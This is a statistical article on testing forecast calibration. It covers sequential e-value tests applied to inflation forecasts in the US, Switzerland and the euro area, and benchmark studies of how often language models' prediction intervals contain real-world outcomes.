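A forecaster who keeps missing quarter after quarter has had a chance to notice the earlier misses and widen the next interval. A model that answers 50 questions about next month's prices at the same time has no such chance, so a cluster of misses caused by a shared event is weaker evidence that the model is miscalibrated. Professional forecasters who answer the same question also tend to miss together. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) found strong correlations between different forecasters' inflation errors in the European Central Bank's survey.

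The analyst therefore has to group such questions by event when calculating how much evidence they provide. Suppose the 500 price questions concern ten events, with 50 questions each, and misses within an event have a correlation of 0.3. The 500 questions contain about as much information as 500/(1 + 49 × 0.3), or 32, independent questions, and their contribution to DQ falls from 125 to about 8. If the 50 questions about each event always hit or missed together, the contribution would fall to 2.5, and the 75% coverage on prices could easily be due to chance.

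## Inflation forecasts in three economies, tested month by month

An ordinary 5% test limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% only if the analyst runs it once, at a time chosen in advance. Suppose a central bank's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and an analyst repeats the test every month with the latest outcome added. For a simple test of whether an average differs from zero, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after 10 tests and 37% after 100. If the analyst never stops testing, a false alarm is eventually certain.

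Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe a weather forecaster who plans to test a year of daily forecasts. If she notices a strong bias after six months and tests then, the p-value isn't valid, because the data prompted the test. If she waits until the end of the year, a later bias in the opposite direction may hide the first. The fluctuation test could find the reversal, but only after all the data are in.

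### A bet against calibration

Arnold and colleagues solve this with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. It works like the payout on a bet of one unit. Before each outcome, the analyst chooses a density f on the interval from 0 to 1. When the outcome arrives, the bet pays f(Z), where Z is the PIT. If the forecasts are calibrated, Z is uniform and the expected payout is the area under f, which is 1, so the bet is fair. It makes money on average only if Z falls where f is high more often than a uniform variable would.

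The analyst starts with one unit and stakes everything on each new bet, so the capital after t outcomes is the running product of the payouts:

eₜ = E₁ · E₂ · … · Eₜ

Statisticians call this product a test supermartingale, which means that it starts at 1, never goes below zero, and has an expected next value no higher than its current value if the forecasts are calibrated. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a process rarely gets large:

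P(eₜ ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the analyst decides to stop as soon as the capital reaches 20. Choosing when to stop can't make a fair game profitable, so the expected capital is still at most 1. If the chance of ever reaching 20 is p, the expected capital is at least 20p, so p is at most 1/20.

The analyst can therefore reject calibration at the 5% level once the product reaches 20, and at the 1% level once it reaches 100. They can check the product after every outcome and continue for as long as they like. The rejection stands even if the product later falls.

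### Learning what to bet on

The bet has to resemble the true distribution of the PITs, which the analyst doesn't know. Arnold and colleagues use the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b:

f(z) = zᵃ⁻¹ · (1 − z)ᵇ⁻¹ / B(a, b)

B(a, b) is a constant that makes the area under the density equal 1. When a and b are both 1, the density is flat and equals 1 for every outcome. Values below 1 make it U-shaped, like the distribution of PITs when forecasts are too narrow. Values above 1 give it the hump that appears when forecasts are too wide, and unequal values give it the slope that comes from bias.

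A bet on the U-shaped Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution multiplies the capital by 2.27 when the PIT is 0.02 or 0.98, and by 0.64 when it is 0.5. After five outcomes with a PIT of 0.02 or 0.98 and three with a PIT of 0.5, the product is 2.27⁵ × 0.64³, or about 16. One more outcome at 0.02 or 0.98 raises it to about 36, past the 5% threshold of 20.

If the PITs followed this distribution, the forecaster's 90% intervals would contain only 71% of outcomes. The capital would typically grow by about 27% per outcome, reaching 20 after 12 or 13 outcomes at that rate. Against a calibrated forecaster, the same bet typically loses about 13% of the capital per outcome, although rare large wins keep the expected payout at 1.

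The analyst fits a and b to all the earlier PITs by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make those PITs most probable. Each fit sets the bet on the next outcome. Arnold and colleagues place no bet on the first ten outcomes, because a fit to so few PITs is unstable.

The test takes longer to detect a change after a long calibrated record, because every earlier PIT counts equally in the fit. Suppose the PITs have been evenly spread and the product is 1, and then every outcome lands at the 99th percentile of its forecast. The product passes 20 after about five such outcomes if the earlier record covers two years of monthly data, and after about nine if it covers ten years.

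The product can also fall while the forecasts are still bad. If the test has fitted a density that favors the tails and the forecasts then become too wide, central outcomes shrink the product. Ten PITs of 0.5 in a row would cut it to about 1% of its previous value. This happened with one-day-ahead wind forecasts for the German town of Schwerin, which Arnold and colleagues tested using a more flexible density than the beta. The product exceeded 10 million at the end of 2011, then fell almost to zero by March 2014. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the direction of the bias changed, and the histogram for the whole period looked close to uniform.

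Monitoring in this way loses surprisingly little statistical power. In simulations with up to 360 outcomes, the beta bet was better than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test at detecting forecasts of the wrong width, and worse at detecting bias. In that comparison, the e-value test could stop as soon as it crossed the threshold. An analyst who looked only at the final e-value would have rejected calibration less often than with the classical tests.

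This test will also flag a forecaster who has always been too cautious, whereas Farran's monitor tests only for a change in the distribution of the PITs.

### Forecasts several months ahead

The running product is valid only if the analyst knows each outcome before the forecaster makes the next forecast. When forecasts are made 12 months ahead, the forecaster has made 11 more by the time an outcome is known. Arnold and colleagues therefore split the forecasts into 12 subsequences, one for each calendar month. They test each January forecast with a bet fitted only to earlier Januaries and do the same for the other months, which gives 12 products. The average of these products is an e-value at any date fixed in advance.

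The analyst isn't free to stop at any time, though. In November 2021, inflation was clearly far above the previous winter's forecasts, so an analyst could guess how the bets due in December and January would turn out. An analyst who stops just before some losing bets come due can profit even if the game is fair.

A stricter stopping rule fixes this. For forecasts h months ahead, the analyst records the highest value that each subsequence has reached, averages these h values, and divides the average by e · ln(h), where e is about 2.718. The inverse of each highest value is a valid p-value, and the divisor comes from a known rule for combining p-values that may depend on one another. The divisor is 3.0 for three months, 4.9 for six and 6.8 for twelve, so at the 1% level the average must reach about 300, 490 or 680 instead of 100.

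*Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (Choe and Ramdas, 2024) studies the general problem of combining evidence from different sets of information. Choe and Ramdas prove that simple averaging can fail, and that functions called adjusters can make each piece of evidence valid before averaging. They also show that, in a sense, some such adjustment is unavoidable.

The higher threshold delays detection, and so does the slow arrival of outcomes. Each subsequence of 12-month forecasts gains one outcome a year, so one that needs ten outcomes before its betting starts must wait ten years. The delay can grow quickly with lead time. In Arnold and colleagues' weather data, the product for uncorrected temperature forecasts in Hamburg passed 100 million after 22 days for forecasts one day ahead, 205 days for two days ahead and 550 days for three. Some of that difference may come from forecast errors,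 which can also change with lead time.

Averaging also suits a batch of language-model answers that all depend on one event. If 50 prices all fall at the 98th percentile of the model's forecasts, multiplying their Beta(0.5, 0.5) e-values gives nearly 10¹⁸, while averaging them gives 2.27. The average is a valid e-value however strongly the outcomes depend on each other.

### Nine models in three economies

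Grob and colleagues applied the method to consumer price inflation in the United States, Switzerland and the euro area. They generated the forecasts themselves, at horizons of 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. They first fitted the models to the earliest 40% of each dataset. Every month after that, they re-estimated each model on all the data up to that month and used it to produce a new distribution for inflation.

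| Economy | Data start | Testing starts after | Monthly forecasts tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | January 1960 | February 1986 | 470 |
| Switzerland | January 1983 | December 1999 | 305 |
| Euro area | January 2001 | September 2010 | 175 |

All three datasets end in April 2025, and the number of forecasts is slightly smaller at longer horizons. Four of the nine models use only past inflation:

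- The no-change forecast centres a normal distribution on the latest inflation rate and sets its width from past errors.
- The rolling mean does the same around the average of the last 20 months.
- The ARIMA model predicts the next change in inflation from the last change.
- The empirical forecast uses the last 20 inflation rates themselves as the distribution.

The other five also use about 20 series on prices, interest rates, money and credit. Three are Bayesian vector autoregressions (BVARs), which predict all the series together from their recent values. They differ in their priors, the assumptions that constrain the estimates when data are scarce. The fourth, a dynamic factor model, summarises the series in a few common factors. The fifth, a distributional random forest, finds past months that resemble the present and bases its forecast mostly on what followed them.

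For forecasts one month ahead, the table compares the KS test on the full sample with the highest value the running product reached. It leaves out the empirical forecast, which Grob and colleagues tested with ranks instead of the KS test.

| Model | US: KS p-value | US: highest product | Euro area: KS p-value | Euro area: highest product | Switzerland: KS p-value | Switzerland: highest product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
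| No change | 0.16 | 1,870 | 0.66 | 1,210 | 0.20 | 2 |
| ARIMA | 0.26 | 18,200 | 0.52 | 200 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Rolling mean | 0.00 | 2 × 10³⁴ | 0.15 | 3 × 10⁷ | 0.02 | 3 × 10⁹ |
| BVAR, diffuse prior | 0.40 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 0.23 | 3 × 10²² | 0.86 | 200 |
| BVAR, Minnesota prior | 0.38 | 2 × 10²² | 0.21 | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 0.87 | 203 |
| BVAR, Normal–Wishart prior | 0.31 | 6 × 10³⁰ | 0.16 | 5 × 10²⁹ | 0.97 | 20,000 |
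| Factor model | 0.10 | 97,000 | 0.82 | 2 × 10⁷ | 0.06 | 1 |
| Random forest | 0.00 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 0.00 | 113 | 0.00 | 1 × 10⁷ |

At the 1% level, the e-values reject 21 of these 24 sets of forecasts and the KS test rejects four. (For the US factor model, Grob and colleagues give the KS p-value as 0.097 in one place and 0.97 in another, but neither would reject.)

The BVARs were overconfident almost everywhere. They were also less accurate than the simplest models. Their typical error for US forecasts one month ahead was 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.36 for ARIMA. Grob and colleagues conclude that simple models often gave the most trustworthy estimates of uncertainty. That is fair as a comparison, but the no-change and ARIMA forecasts also exceeded the threshold of 100 in both the US and the euro area, and looked calibrated only in Switzerland.

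The difference at longer horizons may have more to do with how the models calculate the width of their distributions than with their complexity. The no-change forecast bases the width of its six-month distribution on its own past six-month errors. The BVARs and the factor model add up the variances of six one-month steps, assuming that the errors in those steps are independent. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, as they do in a surge, the distribution is too narrow. This can't explain the BVARs' failures one month ahead, where there is only one step.

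### Why the full-sample test missed so much

Timing explains part of the gap between the two tests. The US factor model's one-month forecasts were too wide in the 1990s, too narrow in the early 2000s and the financial crisis, and about right from 2010. These errors largely cancelled in the full-sample histogram. The product reached 97,000 in the 1990s, then fell during the early 2000s because its bets still assumed the forecasts were too wide.

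Another part of the difference between the tests comes from how they treat the tails, not from timing. The KS test is barely sensitive to how far into the tails an outcome falls, as with the Bank of England's fan charts in 2022, but a U-shaped beta bet is much more sensitive to it. With Beta(0.5, 0.5), a PIT of 0.999999 multiplies the test's wealth by 318, enough to pass the 1% threshold by itself. The Anderson–Darling test would have been a fairer full-sample comparison because it gives the tails more weight.

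In the e-value test, Grob and colleagues ignore the most extreme misses, those with a PIT of exactly 0 or 1, because they would make the beta payout zero or infinite. For a normal distribution, a computer rounds the PIT to 1 only if the outcome is more than about eight standard deviations above the centre. This happened with 9% to 10% of the BVARs' 12-month forecasts for the euro area. The remaining outcomes still gave products above 10⁵².

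The KS test sometimes detected problems that the e-values didn't. It rejected the euro-area rolling mean at 12 months with a p-value of 0.01, while the product of the e-values never exceeded about 5. It also rejected the no-change forecasts for the US at longer horizons, where the e-values were losing power. These rejections are less reliable than they look, because the KS test doesn't account for overlapping forecasts.

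The test most clearly missed miscalibration in the empirical one-month-ahead forecast for the euro area. If that forecast were calibrated, about 10% of outcomes would fall outside the range of the 20 past values or tie with the highest or lowest. The actual share was 46%, yet the product never rose above 1. Perhaps the test began by betting on one end of the distribution, and the product shrank when outcomes moved to the other.

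### How long the alarms took

The delays below are approximate because Grob and colleagues show the evidence on charts and describe its timing without counting months. The delays start in autumn 2008 for the financial crisis and in early 2021 for the euro area's inflation surge.

| Forecasts | Break | When strong evidence appeared | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| US BVARs, all horizons | Financial crisis | 2008–09 | Up to about a year |
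| Swiss BVARs, one month ahead | Financial crisis | During the crisis | Up to about a year |
| US factor model, six months ahead | Financial crisis | 2021 | More than 12 years |
| Euro-area BVAR with Normal–Wishart prior, three months ahead | Inflation surge | By mid-2021 | About six months |
| Euro-area factor model, one month ahead | Inflation surge | Late 2022 | Nearly two years |

The euro-area BVAR set off its alarm when inflation was only about 2%, more than a year before the peak of 10.6% in October 2022. That would have been early enough to be useful, but the model's forecast distributions were so narrow that a modest rise in inflation was enough to trigger the alarm, so it couldn't have been used to predict that inflation was heading for 10%.

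The factor model had been well calibrated before the pandemic, and its errors were harder to distinguish from bad luck. Its product stayed near 1 for most of the sample and began to climb only around the time inflation peaked. It reached about 20 million, then levelled off after 2023, when the forecasts were roughly calibrated again. Anyone relying on the product for a warning would have learned of the problem too late to avoid most of the harm.

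For the US, the evidence against the no-change and ARIMA forecasts came mostly from the 1990s, well before either break. The path of the product can be misleading, as the rolling mean shows. The evidence against the rolling mean grew during calm years and dropped sharply in 2008–09 and 2021–23. This happened because its distributions were too wide in calm periods, like the Bank of England's early fan charts, and the crises produced the large errors that those distributions had allowed for.

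A flat line can also mean that the test hasn't started. Grob and colleagues report that the euro-area BVARs showed no evidence of miscalibration before the pandemic at any horizon. But at the 12-month horizon, a warm-up of ten outcomes in each subsequence would have lasted from late 2010 to about 2021, so the test could hardly have detected miscalibration before then.

Grob and colleagues produced these alarms in retrospect, by running the test on data as published in 2025 with models they chose after both breaks had happened. A central bank running the test starting in 1986 would have had slightly different data and perhaps different models.

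### Correcting forecasts as errors change

An alarm tells the forecaster to change something, and the past PITs also suggest what. If 10% of outcomes have fallen below the forecasts' 2nd percentile, the forecaster can relabel that point as the 10th percentile. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, do this for the whole distribution. If F(y) is the original probability of an outcome at or below y, the corrected probability is

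F*(y) = τ(F(y))

where τ is a rising curve from 0 to 1. The best choice of τ is the cumulative distribution of the PITs themselves. Suppose this is Beta(0.5, 0.5). The corrected 5th percentile is then the original 0.6th percentile, and the corrected 95th is the original 99.4th. For a normal forecast, the 90% interval becomes about 52% wider.

The slope of τ at a PIT is the beta density there, which is also the payout on a bet against calibration with the same parameters. Correcting a forecast multiplies the density it gave to the outcome by that payout, so its log score, the logarithm of that density, rises by the logarithm of the payout. If the running product of the payouts is 20, correcting every forecast with the beta distribution used for the bet would have raised the total log score by ln(20), or about 3.0. If the PITs are already uniform, the forecasts need no correction, and an estimated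 one will on average make them worse.

A static correction fits one curve to all past PITs and updates it occasionally. Like a full-sample test, it misses errors that cancel out over time. Wu and Griffin therefore adjust the curve after each outcome, shifting its parameters a small step in the direction that would have most improved the latest forecast. They run five versions side by side, from one that never changes to one that adapts rapidly, and give the most weight to those that have done best recently.

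This approach still corrects the curve only after errors appear. Their most elaborate method adds a small neural network that uses eight features of each new forecast's shape, such as its width, skew and tails, to adjust the curve before the outcome is known. They tried each method with a beta curve and with a spline, a more flexible curve made of several joined pieces.

In simulations, the adaptive curve without the network did worse than the static one in six of seven scenarios. The exception was a scenario in which the forecasts alternated between too wide and too narrow. When the forecasting models began to disagree and their combined distribution became too wide, the network corrected it in the first period. The adaptive curve alone barely improved the forecasts for at least 30 periods, or seven and a half years of quarterly forecasts. The network succeeded because the change affected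 the shape of the forecast, so it would not detect a shock that left the shape unchanged.

### Results for US inflation

Wu and Griffin tested these methods on quarterly forecasts of US inflation, measured by the GDP price index, for 1961 to 2014. The forecasts came from a weighted combination of four models, with weights that depended on recent performance. The uncorrected forecasts tended to overpredict inflation, and few outcomes fell in the top fifth of the forecast distributions. They failed the KS test and two other tests of uniformity under all 12 settings for how quickly older performance lost influence on the weights.

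After correction, the forecasts passed every uniformity test in every setting, whichever method Wu and Griffin used. The improvement in the forecasts' scores was much less clear. The table shows the average change in score per quarter for one of the 12 settings, where positive numbers mean better forecasts. Asterisks mark changes significant at the 5% level.

| Correction | Log score | 90% interval score | 95% interval score |
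|---|---|---|---|
| Static, beta | +0.032 | +0.014 | +0.058 |
| Static, spline | −0.045 | +0.018 | +0.081 |
| Adaptive, beta | +0.026 | +0.056* | +0.125* |
| Adaptive, spline | +0.013 | +0.027* | +0.036* |
| Adaptive with network, beta | +0.029 | +0.058 | +0.091 |
| Adaptive with network, spline | +0.012 | +0.033* | +0.036* |

None of the changes in the log score is significant. The static beta curve did best on that score, probably because the forecasts were mostly wrong in the same direction throughout. The flexible spline has 13 parameters, which is a lot to estimate from at most 150 PITs, and its static version made the log score worse. The adaptive curves improved the intervals. The largest gain, 0.125, is about 9% of the uncorrected 95% interval score of 1.456.

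The PITs also remained correlated over time after every correction. The forecasts had become calibrated on average, but an analyst could still use past errors to predict the next ones.

Correcting forecasts that don't clearly need it can make them worse. On a shorter sample of 100 quarters, the KS test no longer rejected the combined forecasts' calibration, and the static spline significantly reduced their log score, by 0.13 per quarter. Wu and Griffin also combined the four models with a method that already allows for their biases. Both static corrections made those forecasts significantly worse, and no adaptive correction significantly improved them. For monthly exchange rates, where the original combination was close to calibrated for most currencies, no correction significantly improved its log score.

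The inflation data stop seven years before the surge of 2021, so they can't show whether an adaptive correction would have widened the distributions in time. The method also covers only forecasts one period ahead. Wu and Griffin suggest that longer forecasts could use the same updates with a delay, but a correction for two-year forecasts would always rely on forecasts at least two years old.

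## Language models' prediction intervals for real-world quantities

Users can ask a language model for a range instead of a single number, such as a 90% interval for next month's petrol price. Most tests since 2025 have found these ranges much too narrow. In a test of 1,000 questions drawn from the news, the best model's 90% intervals contained only 79% of outcomes. Some newer models have come close to their stated coverage, but so far only when predicting the results of economics experiments.

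### A thousand questions from the news

The news questions come from QuantSightBench, which Qin and Andriushchenko published in April 2026. They generated the questions automatically from articles, and the answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. One question was by how many million ounces the supply of silver would fall short of demand in 2025 (the answer was 117.6). Qin and Andriushchenko tested 11 models whose training data ended before September 2025. In the main test, each model could search a collection of about 320,000 news articles before giving a lower bound, a median and an upper bound.

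No model reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. If the errors were normally distributed around zero, Gemini's intervals would have been about three-quarters of the width needed for 90% coverage, and DeepSeek's about half.

Coverage on real forecasts may have been even lower, because some of the questions hardly required forecasting. Of the three published examples, one asks how much yearly climate finance rich countries have promised by 2035, a figure governments agreed in November 2024, and another asks for the death toll of an Air India crash in June 2025. A model could have known or looked up both answers.

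### Search, effort and the requested level

Qin and Andriushchenko also asked the questions without the search tool, both with and without a short background text. The background text generally improved coverage. Adding search helped the weaker open models much more than the stronger models, which suggests that the weaker ones had lacked information. GPT-5.1's intervals covered 74.6% of outcomes with search, and between 76.0% and 78.4% with the background text alone.

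The range for GPT-5.1 comes from a test of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. The table shows the coverage of 90% intervals when models had background text but no search.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
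| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

With 1,000 questions, each of these figures has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so Opus 4.5's 7-point gain is probably real. The other differences could be due to chance.

Coverage also depended on how the request was worded. When the prompt included no confidence level for the interval, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 73.6% to 67.0%.

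Three models also gave intervals at the 80%, 90% and 95% levels. All three models' intervals covered too few outcomes at every level, and the shortfall grew as the level rose. This suggests that the models widen their intervals too little when asked for more certainty, rather than making them too narrow by a constant factor. If a model's intervals were always 0.7 times as wide as they should be and errors were normal, its 80% intervals would cover 63% of outcomes, its 90% intervals 75% and its 95% intervals 83%, so the shortfall would shrink from 17 points to 12.

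### Intervals that ignore the requested level

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found a more extreme version of this. Their benchmark, FermiEval, uses rough estimation questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is the exponent of a power of ten, which is 13 for the pennies. They tested small, cheap models that are now well out of date. On average, the models' 99% intervals covered 65% of the answers. GPT-4o-mini's intervals covered 63% when the prompt asked for 90%, 59% for 95%, and 64% for 99%.

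To explain the plateau, they suggest that a model has a reasonable distribution for the answer but uses only a slice of it each time it responds. They call this a perception tunnel. If the slice holds a share β of the probability, and the model reports the central 1 − α of the slice, then

coverage = β · (1 − α)

With a β of 0.65, coverage would be 59% at the 90% level, 62% at 95% and 64% at 99%, which is close to GPT-4o-mini's results. The formula also implies that coverage falls further short as the requested level rises, as it does in QuantSightBench. But the formula only describes the pattern and doesn't show that anything like a tunnel exists inside the model.

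The theory makes the testable prediction that repeated queries should eventually reveal the whole distribution, because the slice is supposed to land in a different place each time. To get a 90% interval, an analyst would ask the same question many times and take the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds. This can work only if the replies differ from one another by about as much as they differ from the truth.

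### Population statistics

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest coverage. Eleven models answered 400 questions about personality traits, health and jobs, such as the percentage of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. The questions were about the past or present, but Hobor and colleagues calculated the answers from raw data so that the models couldn't recall a published figure. The models' 95% intervals covered between 9% and 44% of the answers, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 42.6% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at 9.5%.

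Part of this shortfall may come from the wording. In one sample prompt, the model must estimate the percentage of Germans who are "extremely high in Conscientiousness" and give "a 95% confidence interval". In survey research, a confidence interval usually covers only the error from interviewing a sample instead of everybody. For a result of 20% from 5,000 people, it extends about 1.1 percentage points on each side. A model that gave such an interval would be answering a different question from the one the researchers scored. The sample prompt also doesn't define "extremely high".

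Higher reasoning effort made the intervals wider but didn't consistently improve coverage. The comparison is imperfect because the models didn't answer the same questions at each setting. At low effort, for example, DeepSeek's reasoning model used up its token allowance before answering on 89% of the questions. In a small trial with web search, the median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. Web search therefore can't be assumed to help, although the trial didn't measure coverage.

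### Newer models

The best results so far come from a test in which models predicted the findings of economics experiments. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the public plans that researchers had registered before their studies and had the models forecast each treatment effect, such as how much a pricing scheme would change the share of visitors who buy something. Vivalt used only papers whose results came out in 2026, after each model's training cutoff. The full sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, and the sample for GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, has 862 questions from 21 papers.

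Vivalt asked each model for the 10th and 90th percentiles, which form an 80% interval. The intervals from GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 covered between 74.7% and 82.9% of results, and none of these figures differed significantly from 80%. GPT-5.1's intervals covered only 65.3%.

Opus 4.6 took part in both tests, falling 16 points short on the news questions and at most about 5 points short on the experiments. Something about the task or the prompt must therefore account for much of the difference, and the better result doesn't show that newer models have solved the problem. Vivalt's prompt told the models to allow for sampling error as well as uncertainty about the effect. Standardised effects in economics are also mostly small, so a model can learn roughly how they are distributed, while a question from the news can have almost any answer. GPT-5.1,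 however, fell about 15 points short in both tests.

Repeating the same request changed GPT-6 Astra's central forecasts by 0.011 standard deviations on average, compared with an average error of 0.098. If a recent model uses only a narrow part of its distribution, that part stays nearly the same across requests, so repeated queries would not recover the missing tails.

*Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 on a related task, predicting how a planned change to a machine-learning program would affect the program's performance. On 24 prediction tasks, the model's 80% intervals covered only 51.4% of outcomes. When the prompt included a written explanation of why the change should work, the intervals became 21% wider but covered only 49.3%. The explanation seems not to have helped the model widen its intervals where its errors would be large.

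### How many outcomes a coverage test needs

A simple coverage test compares the number of misses with the number expected. The number of independent outcomes it needs depends on how far coverage has fallen:

n = [(1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the stated coverage and p₁ is the true coverage. The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% in a test that looks only for low coverage, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₀ to p₁. An analyst needs about 33 outcomes to detect a fall from 90% to 75%, about 70 for a fall to 80%, and about 250 for a fall to 85%. A language model can answer 70 questions in minutes, whereas a central bank makes its forecasts quarterly, so an analyst testing a model only has to wait for the outcomes.

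Prediction intervals for questions about the same event tend to miss together, so each question adds less information than an independent one would. If each event produces m questions whose misses have a correlation of ρ, n questions provide about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, if the 1,000 questions in QuantSightBench came from 200 events with five questions each, and the correlation was 0.3, they would provide about as much information as 455 independent questions.

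The 1,000 questions still provide enough independent evidence to show that the overconfidence in QuantSightBench is not an accident of a few shared events. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11-point shortfall would stop being significant only if they were equivalent to about 20 independent questions or fewer. The ranking of the models is less certain because Gemini leads Grok 4 by less than 3 points.

Shared events matter much more for Vivalt's favourable result. GPT-6 Astra's 862 questions come from only 21 papers, about 41 per paper. With the same correlation of 0.3, they would carry about as much information as 66 independent questions, and calibrated 80% intervals could easily cover anywhere from 70% to 90% of them. A model with a true coverage of 72% would also land in that range more often than not. Vivalt rightly gives each paper equal weight, but we would need many more papers to conclude firmly that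 the newest models are calibrated.

Ning and colleagues treat each of their 24 tasks as one unit for the same reason. Even if the tasks provided only 24 independent outcomes, calibrated 80% intervals would usually cover at least 64% of them. DeepSeek's coverage of about half is too low to be due to chance.

### Which way the intervals miss

Coverage shows how often outcomes miss the interval, but not whether they fall above or below it. In QuantSightBench, models also give a median, so an analyst can sort the outcomes into four cells, as in a coarse PIT histogram. If the 90% interval is central, with equal probability beyond each end, 5% of outcomes should fall below the lower bound, 45% between the lower bound and the median, 45% between the median and the upper bound, and 5% above the upper bound.

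The table shows two invented models with the same coverage of 80% on 200 independent questions.

| | Below the lower bound | Lower bound to median | Median to upper bound | Above the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Model A | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Model B | 6 | 62 | 98 | 34 |

The chi-squared statistic is 22.2 for model A and 68.6 for model B, and both exceed the 5% critical value of 7.8. As in Wallis's test with four equally likely ranges, each statistic splits into components for different faults. The coverage component is 22.2 for both models, because both have 40 misses instead of the expected 20. Model A's other components are zero, so its only fault is that its intervals are too narrow. Model B also has components of 39.2 for the imbalance between high and low misses and 7.2 for the imbalance between the two inner cells. Its whole forecast is too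 low, and widening the intervals equally on both sides would not correct that.

The four-cell test requires a central interval, with 5% of the probability on each side, but QuantSightBench's prompt doesn't specify one. A calibrated model could reasonably leave 2% below the interval and 8% above. It would then fail the test, although half the outcomes should still fall on each side of the median and 90% inside the interval. Asking for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles would remove the ambiguity. Qin and Andriushchenko report only total coverage, so we don't know whether the misses were above or below the intervals.

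### Grouping by the answer or by the forecast

Qin and Andriushchenko grouped the questions by the size of the true answer to find out where the models fail. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of the answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. The researchers concluded that the models have trouble with scale. But grouping questions by their outcome can make even a perfect forecaster look poorly calibrated.

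*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses a simulation to show that judging forecasters only after extreme events, such as disasters, favors those who always predict them. Each simulated outcome is the sum of a predictable part with a variance of 1/3 and noise with a variance of 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part, while an "extremist" adds 2.5 to it every time. Over all 10,000 outcomes, the perfect forecaster's average error is 0.64 and the extremist's is 2.51. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist does better, with an average error of 1.16 compared with the perfect forecaster's 1.35.

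The same thing happens with intervals. In this simulation, the perfect forecaster's 90% intervals cover more than 99% of outcomes near 0 but only 51% of outcomes near 2. Outcomes near 2 usually result from large positive noise, which no forecaster could have predicted.

Selection by outcome distorts the QuantSightBench results more if the models are worse at predicting an answer's size. Suppose the true answers, measured in powers of ten, have a standard deviation of 2. If a calibrated forecaster is typically wrong by a factor of 1.6, its 90% intervals will still cover about 89% of answers two standard deviations above the average. If it is typically wrong by a factor of ten, they will cover 77%. Selection could therefore explain the whole drop only if the models were often wrong by more than a factor of ten. The models probably do have some trouble with large numbers, but the breakdown of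 results can't show how much.

The remedy is to group by something known before the outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping by the forecast itself. For QuantSightBench, this would mean grouping the questions by the model's stated median and checking whether coverage is 90% in each group.

Another breakdown in QuantSightBench has a similar flaw. Every model gave wider intervals when its estimates were less accurate, but this could happen even if the models had no sense of their own uncertainty, because the breakdown divides both width and error by the true answer. For example, if a model always gives an estimate of 100 and an interval from 50 to 150, its relative width is 5 and its relative error is 4 when the answer is 20, but both are 0.5 when the answer is 200. Vivalt avoids this problem by measuring both in standard deviations and grouping by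 width, and still finds larger errors where the intervals are wider. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested six older models on estimates of real-world quantities and found only a weak link between accuracy and confidence.

Grouping questions by the number of searches is fair because the model chooses that number before the outcome is known. Coverage fell from about 86% after one search to 65% after five. Qin and Andriushchenko plausibly attribute this to harder questions, but a calibrated model would have given wider intervals on those questions and still covered 90%. Even with only 20 independent questions, a calibrated model would have about a 1 in 400 chance of coverage as low as 65%, which is 7 misses instead of the expected 2. The paper's figures pool all the models, so part of the decline may have occurred because the less calibrated models searched more often.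 Repeating the comparison within each model would show whether it did.

### Testing before and after a change

These benchmarks show that models are overconfident, but not whether their calibration worsened after conditions changed. QuantSightBench covers a single five-month period, and the answers in FermiEval don't change. If a model's intervals contain 75% of outcomes today, they may have contained either 75% or 88% before the change.

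To detect a change, an analyst would keep the model, its settings and the prompt fixed, ask the same kinds of question before and after a shock such as an oil embargo, and compare coverage in the two periods. Regularly published figures, such as monthly food prices or weekly airline passenger numbers, suit this well. All the outcomes would have to come after the model's training cutoff.

This comparison needs more data than a test against a stated level, because the analyst has to estimate coverage in both periods. Detecting a fall in coverage from 90% to 80% takes about 160 independent outcomes in each period, compared with 70 in total for the test against a stated level. Detecting a fall from 75% to 65% takes about 260 in each period.

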